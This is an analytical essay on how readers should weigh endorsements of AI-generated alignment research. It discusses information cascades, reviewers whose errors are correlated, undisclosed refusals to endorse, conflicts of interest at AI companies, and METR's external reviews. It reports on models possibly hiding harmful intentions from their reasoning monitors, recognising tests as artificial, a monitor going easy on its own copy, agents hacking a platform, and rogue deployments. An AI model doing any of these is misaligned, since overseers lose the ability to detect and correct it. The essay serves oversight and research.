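Alignment researchers mostly become known for their own discoveries. These show that a researcher can produce good ideas, but not how often they would approve bad ideas from other people or AI systems. A relevant record can be narrow. The NeurIPS authors who rejected the two AI-written papers did not need to be famous to judge them, because they had worked on the same questions. If a researcher is known for finding errors in experiments, that record is relevant when they vouch for an agent's statistics, but much less so when they vouch for an overall safety assessment.

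How soon a mistake surfaces depends on the claim. Anyone with the model and the code can find a benchmark score that an agent misreported within days, but if the agent wrongly concludes that a deception test predicts how a model will behave in use, the mistake may stay hidden for years. Even good behaviour after release would not confirm that the test works, since the model may never have been in a situation that would lead it to deceive anyone.

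Slow feedback also makes careless endorsers hard to identify. Suppose a careful endorser and a careless one have each vouched for 40 such conclusions, and 4 of the careful endorser's and 12 of the careless endorser's are wrong. If each mistake independently has a one-in-twelve chance of coming to light within five years, the careless endorser has about a one-in-three chance of having no known mistakes at the end of that time. Readers may then give this person's next endorsement more weight than it deserves.

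It is also unclear that famous endorsers have more at stake. Roughly,

expected loss = P(the mistake comes to light) × P(people blame the endorser if it does) × damage to the endorser's reputation

A famous researcher could have ten times as much reputation to lose as an unknown one and still have less reason to be careful. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an unknown researcher with 10 units of reputation to lose wrongly vouches for a benchmark result. If the chance of exposure is 60% and the chance of then being blamed is 80%, the expected loss is 4.8 units. Now suppose a famous researcher with 100 units to lose wrongly vouches for a prediction about a released model. If those chances are 5% and 20%, the expected loss is 1 unit.

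People may well be less likely to blame an endorser when the claim is fuzzy. An endorser who never disclosed what they checked can say the mistake was in a part they took on trust. If most experts had the same blind spot, the endorser can truthfully add that nearly everyone would have approved the work. An established scientist's career may also survive an error that would end a newcomer's. Some endorsers have financial interests that could outweigh any risk to their reputation.

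### The endorser, the laboratory and the AI system

AI-generated research with a well-known endorser often has other famous names attached, which may include the laboratory that published it and the AI system that wrote it.

Tomkins and colleagues estimated the effects of a famous author and a top company separately. The multiplier was larger for the company, but the estimates are too uncertain to show which matters more (the 95% intervals run from about 1.3 to 3.4 for companies and from 1.05 to 2.5 for authors). In their model the effects multiply, so a famous author at a top company would raise a 30% chance of a favourable review to 59%. If readers treat endorsements the same way, a famous employee of a famous laboratory would get credit for both. Yet the two reputations overlap, because a laboratory's reputation comes partly from its employees. A laboratory may also be famous mainly for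 building capable models, which is a poor guide to how well it judges their safety.

An AI system can have prestige of its own. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found that messages were about as persuasive when labeled as coming from an expert AI model as when labeled as coming from a policy expert. A model with a brilliant record in mathematics might similarly get credit for its alignment research, although verifiable proofs are little evidence of its skill at fuzzy tasks. Its endorser would then be adding a second reputation that also came from crisp work.

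Many people think less of something when they learn that an AI produced it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found this in a representative sample of British adults. In *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025), participants trusted text more when its label named a human source rather than an AI, but they trusted AI-written text more than text from professionals, whichever label it had. Such people could be wary of AI in general and still find a particular AI-written argument convincing.

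The AI's reputation can also affect the person who uses it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated a physician's competence at 3.85 on average when AI wasn't mentioned and at 3.66 when the physician used it for diagnosis. The drop is small, and alignment researchers may not react as the public does. If they do, endorsers would risk some standing by vouching for AI-generated research even when it is sound, and those with a reputation to protect might turn down good results as well as bad ones.

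## What happens when researchers rely on their colleagues' sign-off?

Endorsers often open a paper already knowing what their colleagues decided about it. If three have approved it, a fourth with doubts may reasonably suspect the doubts are mistaken and approve it too. Readers then see four approvals, which may reflect the independent judgement of only one or two people.

### How an information cascade starts

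*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) showed that even people who only want to get the answer right, and who sensibly learn from earlier decisions, can end up copying one another instead of using their own information, and that the group does worse as a result. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presented a similar model of this pattern, which is known as an information cascade.

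In their model, applied to reviewers, a result has a 50% chance of being sound, and reviewers decide in turn whether to approve it. Each one reads the paper and forms a private judgement that is right 70% of the time. These judgements are independent of one another, given whether the result is sound. Each reviewer also sees whether the earlier ones approved, but not why.

The first reviewer has only their own judgement and follows it. The second reviewer also follows their own judgement if it agrees with the first reviewer's. If it disagrees, the two equally reliable judgements cancel out, the probability returns to 50%, and the second reviewer tosses a coin.

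Suppose both approve. The third reviewer knows that the first judged the result to be sound, and that the second either agreed or had doubts and tossed a coin. Together, the two approvals raise the probability that the result is sound to 75%. If the third reviewer privately judges it to be flawed, the probability falls only to 57%, so they approve either way. The fourth can work this out and learns nothing from the third approval. They are therefore in the same position as the third and also approve, as does everyone after them. In the same way, if the first two refuse, everyone after them refuses. If one approves and the other refuses, their decisions cancel out and the third reviewer is in the same position as the first.

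There is a 79% chance that a cascade has begun after two reviewers, and a 96% chance after four. About 25% of cascades settle on the wrong answer. Since one reviewer working alone would be wrong 30% of the time, an endless line of reviewers is only about five points better than the first person in it. If 11 reviewers voted without seeing each other's verdicts, the majority would be wrong only 8% of the time. The same calculation for other levels of accuracy gives these figures:

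| One reviewer is wrong | A long line of reviewers settles on the wrong answer | The majority of 11 separate votes is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 37% | 25% |
| 30% | 25% | 8% |
| 20% | 14% | 1% |
| 10% | 6% | 0.03% |

More accurate reviewers make fewer mistakes in a cascade, but they also leave more of what they know unused, partly because their cascades tend to start sooner.

In an extreme case, many approvals can be weak evidence that a result is sound. Suppose a result is flawed. The first reviewer misses the problem, the second notices it but tosses a coin and approves, and the next nine also notice it and approve. Eleven people have now signed off on a result that ten of them privately thought was flawed. A reader who treated these approvals as independent would put the odds that the result is sound at about 11,000 to 1, when they should be about 3 to 1.

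Who reviews first also matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first reviewer is right 75% of the time and all the others 70%. The second reviewer should then follow the first even when they disagree, as should everyone after them, and the group is right 75% of the time. If the first reviewer is right only 65% of the time, the second should follow their own judgement instead. Later reviewers then learn from more than one person, and a long line of reviewers ends up right 79% of the time. If a laboratory's most respected researcher always reads a paper first, later reviewers may therefore just repeat that person's verdict.

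The model depends on reviewers seeing verdicts without reasons. If each reviewer could also see what earlier ones had privately concluded, a long enough run of doubts would change the group's decision. In the invented endorsement chain, the researcher may have had reservations, but the team lead heard only "looks sound". A yes-or-no verdict also loses information. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a result by Lee that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, they generally converge on the correct one.

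### What breaks a cascade

A cascade doesn't get stronger as it gets longer. In the example, the probability that the result is sound is 75% after two approvals and still 75% after two hundred. A small amount of new public information can therefore end the cascade. Suppose someone publishes a rerun of the experiment that finds a problem, and such reruns are right only 65% of the time, which is less often than a single reviewer. The next reviewer who judges the result to be flawed should refuse to approve it, because the rerun and the reviewer's own judgment together lower the probability that it is sound to 41%.

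Repeated public information makes a correct cascade much more likely. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated outcomes for a line of 1,000 people whose private judgements are right 75% of the time. With no public information, they end up in the correct cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% if one public signal arrives on average over the whole line, and to 98% if ten do. However, a weak signal that arrives before anyone has decided can leave some people worse off, because it can make the first decisions less informative. A company could have this effect on its reviewers by announcing a promising result before anyone has reviewed it.

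A better-informed person who arrives late can also break a cascade. In the 70% example, someone who is right more than about 75% of the time should trust their own judgement over any number of earlier approvals. The NeurIPS authors who rejected the two AI-written papers might well have been in this position, since they had spent months on the same questions.

Real cascades may be harder to break than those in the model, where reviewers know exactly how little evidence a long run of approvals is based on. A researcher who sees that twenty respected colleagues approved a paper may assume that most of them checked it, and dismiss a failed rerun as a mistake.

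### Do people follow others this readily?

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) combined data from 13 laboratory experiments on social learning and found that when players would have done better to follow others against their own information, they usually didn't. The average player gave up their own information only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified doing so.

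Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) dispute how irrational this was. In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, they argue that Weizsäcker's test could detect irrationality where there was none, because he estimated quantities that the experimenters had told the players, such as how reliable their information was.

If people are this stubborn, readers benefit. A stubborn reviewer is more likely to be wrong personally, but their verdict gives everyone who comes later more information. In the 70% example, the third reviewer has a private doubt but sees two approvals, and the odds that the doubt is mistaken are only about 1.3 to 1. Weizsäcker's average player would not give in at those odds. If every reviewer waited for odds of 2 to 1 before going against their own judgment, and everyone knew it, about 16% of cascades would settle on the wrong answer instead of 25%.

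It is doubtful how far this applies to a research team. A researcher who disagrees with a more senior colleague may be less confident in their own judgement than a player in a laboratory game, and may have more to lose by sticking to it.

Medicine provides some evidence about whether professionals copy each other. Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed almost routinely on millions of children without support from controlled studies. An English medical panel described it as a ritual with no particular reason or result. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others three times as much, and only medical opinion seemed to explain the difference. Doctors copying others in their region would produce this pattern. But Bikhchandani and colleagues picked examples that fitted their theory, and local differences in training could have produced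 a similar pattern.

### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

Reviewers can also be wrong together without ever seeing each other's verdicts. They may have learned from the same teachers, accept the same theory, or use the same AI model to help them read. Suppose that n reviewers each score a paper and that every pair of them has errors with a correlation of r, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. If all the reviewers are equally accurate, the average of their scores is as reliable as the average from this many independent reviewers:

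equivalent number of independent reviewers = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Adding reviewers tends to cancel out their unrelated errors, but not the errors they share. Ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent reviewers, and adding more like them can never raise that figure above two. The tenth adds only 0.02 of an independent reviewer. An equally accurate person with unrelated errors would add one full independent reviewer, provided that readers gave this person's opinion its proper weight instead of averaging all eleven opinions equally.

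The formula is for scores, so it applies only roughly to approvals and refusals. It also assumes that every pair of reviewers is equally correlated. But two interpretability researchers may share many errors with each other and few with a statistician, so who the additional reviewers are matters more than how many there are.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors in automated alignment research to human reviewers' biases, common assumptions and methods, and the agents' shared training. A paper's reviewers may therefore share a blind spot with each other and with the agent that wrote it.

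### When reviewers use the same AI

Reviewers' use of AI adds to this problem. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) compared the ICLR 2026 reviews that detection software had labelled as AI-generated with all the others. The labelled reviews resembled each other slightly more than the others did.

They found a larger difference when they had AI agents review 60 of the papers. The agents' reviews of a given paper averaged 0.88 on a measure of textual similarity where identical reviews score 1, while the human reviews averaged 0.81. The agents also repeated questions across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas the most common phrases in the ICLR reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

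The scores are better evidence of shared mistakes than similar wording is. Scores from different AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, and that gap suggests a shared bias. The 0.49 alone would not, since competent reviewers should agree to some extent, and Tomkins and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between human reviewers at a 2017 conference. At ICLR itself, where 8,015 papers received both kinds of review, the scores in AI-generated reviews were worse than human scores at predicting which papers the conference accepted.

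An AI reviewer can still help the person who uses it. Baumann and colleagues report a survey from another conference, AAAI 2026, in which participants preferred AI-generated reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and raising points nobody had considered. But the AI reviews also contained more technical errors and exaggerated minor issues. So AI could make each reviewer somewhat better at spotting errors, while the group as a whole notices fewer different things.

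An invented example shows how much this could matter. Three endorsers each approve 90% of sound results and 40% of flawed ones. If their verdicts are conditionally independent, three approvals raise the probability that a result is sound from 50% to 92%. Suppose instead that all three ask the same AI model to summarise the paper and point out its weaknesses. For 30 of every 100 flawed results, the model misses the flaw and all three endorsers approve. Each endorser independently approves one in seven of the other 70. Each still approves 40% of flawed results overall, so their individual records look the same. But three approvals now raise the probability only to 71%, barely more than the 69% from a single approval.

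Readers usually can't tell whether this has happened. ICML 2026, another leading machine-learning conference, assigned some papers to reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. The organisers put hidden watermarks in the PDFs and caught reviewers breaking this agreement in about 1% of all the conference's reviews. Other violations may have gone undetected. An endorser who truthfully says they read a paper may also not think to mention that an AI model suggested what to look for.

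Using a different company's model should help, but perhaps not much, because Kirgis and colleagues found that the two companies' models made closely matching mistakes.

### Ten papers that share one assumption

Correlation between papers is harder to notice than correlation between reviewers, because a separate expert may have approved each paper for good reasons. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new AI agent is not scheming. All ten rely on the same account of why agents behave as they do, the persona selection model, but the people assessing the papers don't know this.

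Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of scheming before testing. Each of ten papers reports a test that a harmless agent always passes and a scheming one passes half the time. An agent that passes all ten is then 99.9% likely to be harmless. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared account is wrong, in which case a scheming agent would pass every test. The probability that the agent is harmless then falls to 91%. An eleventh test that relied on the same account would barely change that figure, but one that didn't rely on it would raise it to 95%.

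Ten endorsers cannot fix this by each reading the paper they endorsed more carefully. Each may have been asked whether the experiment was sound, and correctly said yes. Somebody has to identify the assumptions that all the papers share, which may not be stated in any of them.

Relying on fewer papers would make it easier to see what they have in common, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that if an AI agent picks the most important ones, the assessors must trust its choice. They mention another option, Bayesian belief networks, which engineers have proposed for safety cases. These diagrams show how the probability of one claim depends on others, but they can include only the connections their makers have noticed.

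### Sign-off by citation

Researchers also rely on each other's sign-off when they cite papers they haven't checked. Suppose one paper presents some evidence that a deception test predicts how models behave after release. Five later papers use the test and cite the first to justify it. A safety report then cites all six. A reader could easily conclude that six teams support the test, when only one has examined whether it works.

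The claim may also become stronger as later papers cite it. If the first paper says that the test may predict behaviour in one family of models, a later author with little space might write that it "predicts behaviour after release", and the next author might copy that sentence. Each citation would be accurate enough to pass an ordinary check. AI agents that write many papers and cite each other could quickly build up this kind of support, even if none of them invents a reference.

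Citing unchecked work is usually unavoidable. Bikhchandani and colleagues observe that very few people have examined the evidence that the earth is round, and even physicists cannot carefully examine the evidence for every major theory. They therefore expect a theory's success to depend on the reputation of its early supporters. Such trust does little harm when others have tested the theory many times and could do so again, but a claim about a model that only one company can study has had no such testing.

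### Endorsements that never appeared

A list of endorsers seldom shows how many people the researchers asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI developer asks five experts to endorse a result that has a 50% chance of being sound. As before, each expert approves 90% of sound results and 40% of flawed ones, and their verdicts are conditionally independent. Three approve, and the developer publishes their names. The other two judge the result to be flawed but say nothing in public.

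A reader who knows only about the three approvals puts the probability that the result is sound at 92%:

likelihood ratio of three approvals = (0.9 / 0.4)³ ≈ 11.4

An expert refuses 10% of sound results and 60% of flawed ones, so each refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.6, or one-sixth. Counting both refusals gives

likelihood ratio of all five verdicts = 11.4 × (1/6)² ≈ 0.32

and the probability drops to 24%. The result is probably flawed, although three competent and honest people have vouched for it.

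The two experts may have declined because they had no time, or because they did not want their names on a company's work. If experts declined only when they were too busy to read the paper, their refusals would not change the probability. If half of all experts decline without reading the paper for such reasons, and the rest read it and decide as before, two unexplained refusals lower the probability from 92% to 84%. So a reader who learns only that two people declined should lose some confidence, but much less than one who knows that they found a problem.

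A developer can also keep asking experts until enough of them approve. If it approaches up to ten and stops once three have approved, it will get three endorsements for nearly every sound result and for 83% of flawed ones. For a reader who knows this, three endorsements raise the probability that the result is sound only from 50% to 55%. If the supply of experts were unlimited, the endorsements would not raise it at all.

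The developer need not intend to mislead anyone, since its staff may sincerely believe that the experts who declined misunderstood the paper. Journals have a similar problem because an author can send a rejected paper elsewhere. In the cascade model, a second referee who hears about the first rejection becomes more likely to reject the paper too, so a good paper could be rejected unfairly. But if nobody hears about the rejections, a bad paper needs only one lenient referee to be accepted.

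### Deferring as a division of labour

Researchers still have good reason to rely on each other. If each check takes a week, ten people who all check the same ten results need 100 weeks of work, but only ten if they split the results between them. They could use the time they save to rerun experiments or check results that nobody would otherwise have examined. A person who defers may even be right more often. In the 70% example, later reviewers who follow the cascade are right about 75% of the time, compared with 70% if they had trusted only themselves. But deferring misleads people who count each approval as a separate check.

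Alignment research is a small field, so a paper's reviewers may already know each other's views. For example, Bowkis and colleagues criticise an automation plan that draws partly on proposals by Jan Leike and Joshua Clymer, and they thank both in their paper's acknowledgements for review and discussions. This was probably good for the paper, because people with some reason to disagree had read it. But if Leike or Clymer later praised the paper, the praise would come from someone who had already been involved in reviewing or discussing it.

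Whether deferring to a colleague does harm depends largely on what people tell others. A researcher who trusts a colleague's check of the code can sensibly build on that code without reading it. But if the same researcher signs the paper without mentioning this, readers will think that two people checked the code. It works much better if the researcher checks something else, such as whether the test situations resemble real use, and says which part they checked. Readers can then rely on both signatures without counting the same check twice.

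## Can a developer's staff vouch for their own AI's research?

Many of the people who sign off on AI-generated alignment research are employees of the company that built the AI. They can often read its training records and rerun its experiments, which few outsiders can do. They also have a stake in the result, because a company that can't show a model is safe may have to delay releasing it.

### How interests affect honest reviewers

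An endorser's interests can raise their false-endorsement rate even if they never lie. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of an agent's results are sound, and that a researcher's check passes 90% of the sound ones and 40% of the flawed ones. A result that passes has a 69% chance of being sound. Now suppose the researcher wants good news, so they accept any result that passes, but when one fails, they suspect the check went wrong and run a second one, accepting the result if it passes. If the two checks are independent, the researcher now approves 99% of sound results and 64% of flawed ones, and the chance that an approved result is sound drops to 61%.

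The extra checking did harm only because the researcher applied it unevenly. If the researcher had checked every result twice and run a third check whenever the first two disagreed, an approved result would have had a 73% chance of being sound.

Money is the most obvious reason to treat good and bad news differently. Employees' salaries depend on the company's survival, and their shares usually gain value when its products sell. This may matter more than usual at Anthropic, which is preparing to go public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even a shareholder who wouldn't approve work they think is flawed may be swayed in a borderline case, because a delay has a definite cost, whereas the harm from a mistaken approval is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people.

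A release schedule limits how long people look for problems. If a safety report is due on Friday, a reviewer who would have found the telltale file name the following Tuesday will sign without seeing it. Asking to see a colleague's raw data can feel like an accusation, so a loyal reviewer may accept a friend's word for something they would ask a stranger to document. Researchers who are proud of a model, having spent years on it and watched it solve problems they could not, may expect discoveries from it and mistake an odd result caused by a bug for one.

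People who joined a company to make AI safer may have the strongest wish to be allowed to continue. If they conclude that a model is too dangerous to run, they could lose a tool they need for their research, and they may fear that a less careful competitor would take the lead. They could be right about both, but anyone who thinks stopping would make the world less safe has a respectable reason to interpret each doubtful result favorably.

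### What medicine has learned about sponsors

Medical researchers have studied conflicts of interest for much longer. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had other funding. The sponsored studies more often found that the product worked and more often drew favourable conclusions, but their conclusions agreed less well with their results. On most standard measures of bias, such as how researchers had assigned patients to treatments, the sponsored studies looked no worse than the others.

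The difference may come from decisions that those measures don't cover, such as which treatment to compare a drug with or which results to publish. Part of it could also arise without bias, if companies mostly pay for trials of drugs that already look promising.

AI companies make similar decisions when they choose benchmarks and write up results. For example, Anthropic's announcement of its fixes for ten alignment failures made a stronger claim about side effects than the paper's appendix did. We can reasonably expect a bias in the same direction, but we can't estimate its size from the evidence in medicine. Outsiders can check a drug more easily than an unreleased model. Company staff are also closer to their product than a university doctor with an industry grant is to a drug. And a safety assessment depends more on judgement than a count of deaths or heart attacks does, so the assessors'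 interests can probably affect it more.

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had participants estimate the value of coins in jars, with help from advisers who had a better view of the jars. Participants earned more for accurate estimates, but some advisers earned more when participants guessed too high. These advisers inflated their suggestions, and inflated them further when the incentive was disclosed to participants. Participants who were told of the conflict discounted the advice, but not by enough, and did worse than those who weren't told. Advisers may have exaggerated to offset the expected discount, or felt that misleading someone was more acceptable after a warning.

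This applies only partly to a safety report. The advisers were playing a short game with strangers and had no professional standards to uphold. Readers of a safety report also already know who employs its authors, so formally disclosing this should change little for either group. But readers seem likely to share the participants' difficulty, because knowing that an endorser owns shares in the company doesn't tell them how much to discount the endorsement.

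### How companies assess their own models

Anthropic has documented its process in unusual detail. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, and judged it very low but not negligible. Two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, reviewed the report for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team. *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, a talk by the team's leader, describes an internal review mandate in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had access to the same information as Bowman and colleagues, checked their facts and redid much of the analysis. It disagreed with some of the framing but accepted the conclusion.

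A second team reduces some conflicts of interest more than others. Its members have less pride invested in a report they did not write, and their job is to find fault. But they work for the same company as the authors and probably also want it to succeed.

Anthropic later relied mainly on a survey of its own staff to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none of the 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement within three months, even with better tools. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, points out that this overstates the result. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, three participants had at first said that such a replacement was likely within three months, and two that it was already possible. All five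 changed their answers after a follow-up.

They may have misread the question, and METR is very uncertain whether the follow-up put pressure on them. But if Anthropic questioned only those who gave the unwelcome answer, its checking was lopsided in the same way as in the invented example, because a participant who said no by mistake would not have had the same chance to correct it.

Staff do not always err towards reassurance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, in informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Faster AI development is generally more worrying for safety, but a large speedup also reflects well on a product these employees helped build. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not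 speed up the company by the same amount.

Anthropic also uses its models as judges. In September 2026, it estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. A model has no financial stake in the company, but when it judges its own work it may miss the same problems it missed while doing it. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR discussed small tests of whether the model, acting as a monitor, would ignore bad behaviour by another copy of itself. Claude Opus 4.5 had graded most of these tests. METR recommended that Anthropic use several different language models for important reviews and have people check their judgements.

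Other companies also rely on their own staff. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, reviewed evidence on dangerous capabilities and advised the company's leaders. Google DeepMind publishes in-house assessments of its Gemini models under its Frontier Safety Framework. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). A company has little reason to flatter a competitor's models, although it may go easy on them if the competitor is about to publish findings about the company's own. The exercise covered only public models, so it could not replace a check before release.

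### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, though AI companies give it access to models and tokens to run them. It has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but found fault with some of the evidence.

The most important discovery came from the first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, then asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions about the model. Some concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out. Anthropic first replied that its training had involved a negligible amount of this pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated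 and found that the pressure may not have been negligible. Anthropic (2025) then acknowledged in the report that training had "likely disincentivized these models from revealing harmful information" in their reasoning.

Anthropic's staff had the relevant records but gave a wrong answer about their own company's training until an outsider pressed them, though there is no sign that anybody lied. METR still had to trust them on other matters, such as how much more computing power had effectively gone into Opus 4, which it could not directly verify. It also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That person's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

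METR's main disagreement in 2025 was that Opus 4 might pursue bad aims almost instinctively, without reasoning about them in writing. It thought this was unlikely to create much risk in such a limited model. In March 2026, METR reviewed the report on Opus 4.6 and was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from the company's tests, because the model could have recognised that many of the tests were artificial.

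Anthropic had also told METR privately that one sabotage test had faults and had probably made Opus 4.6 look more skilled than it was. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about unnoticed faults in other experiments. METR added that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is good evidence, but it did not yet exist when Anthropic decided to release the model.

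METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that argued there was very little risk of a catastrophe from models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The evidence included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of the model and because there were no public reports of the model automating an important field.

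METR rejected Anthropic's argument but reached the same conclusion for different reasons, so by Goldman's test it was not simply reflecting that argument. Its agreement is therefore better evidence about the risk. But a reader who learned only that METR agreed would think too highly of Anthropic's reasoning, and might then trust the company's next report more than it deserves.

A review of a revised report can also mislead readers. An earlier version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had corrected its report. The corrections improved the report but hid how often Anthropic had made mistakes. METR later published its reviews of both the original and the revised versions. For the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) recommends reading its review of the version it first received.

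The latest disagreement is over whether Anthropic's models have crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Staff have a particular conflict of interest on this question, because saying that their company has crossed one of its own thresholds invites demands for more safeguards or a slower pace.

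### Reviewing a company's case or building another

A reviewer who starts from a company's report can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but may not think to ask about an experiment the company never ran. METR's list of assumptions partly addressed this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further by building its own case from scratch.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR chose to investigate whether AI agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It combined the companies' information with its own tests and concluded that agents plausibly could start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust.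 This is compatible with Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophe was very low, since a small rogue deployment need not lead to one. But someone who had read only that the risk was "very low" might not have expected that agents could plausibly start a rogue deployment at all.

METR discloses the concessions it made to get this access. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR objected to redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, tried not to invite comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It explains that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and it stands by its conclusions.

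So an evaluator with no shares and no fee can still want to keep its access. METR's candour helps readers, but, as with the coin jars, they still don't know how much to discount the evaluator's judgement. Companies also choose which evaluators get access. If they favour those who are easy to work with, readers may overestimate how much an invited evaluator's approval shows, even if every evaluator is honest.

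### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. In one test, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught problems like this because they arose much earlier in development.

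Anthropic began by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Unlike banks, however, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators.

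Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. This is a good standard, but Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, seems to fit it poorly. Anthropic pays for Accenture's work, and the two already run a joint business group (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

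OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them credible partners but argues that their access falls short of what Altman promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to consulting than to vouching publicly for the research. Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work against their developers. The claims are fixed in advance, but Apollo can run its own experiments on them, so its work falls somewhere between reviewing OpenAI's case and building a separate one.

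The agreements differ most in what a company can do to the findings before the public sees them.

| Work | What the company can do, or could do, before publication |
| --- | --- |
| METR's review, October 2025 | Check it for confidential information; Anthropic changed nothing |
| METR's review, March 2026 | Redact sensitive information or veto the whole review; METR reworded one minor point |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withdraw silently before approving its own information, or redact that information; no right to approve the report |
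| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | Require redactions in narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public; no veto |
| SecureBio's review of chemical and biological risks for Anthropic | Refuse permission to publish |
| Apollo's embedded team at OpenAI | Ask for redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable; decline to confirm what staff said |

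Companies have mostly given up the right to block METR's findings, but readers may still be unable to see the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, assessed how much AI was speeding up development at Anthropic. The assessment began before the embedding programme and was separate from it. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

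Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable argument, but a company protecting only its profits would make it too. METR has less of a conflict of interest than the staff, but the reader still has to take its word for most of the evidence.

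### When an insider's word is worth more

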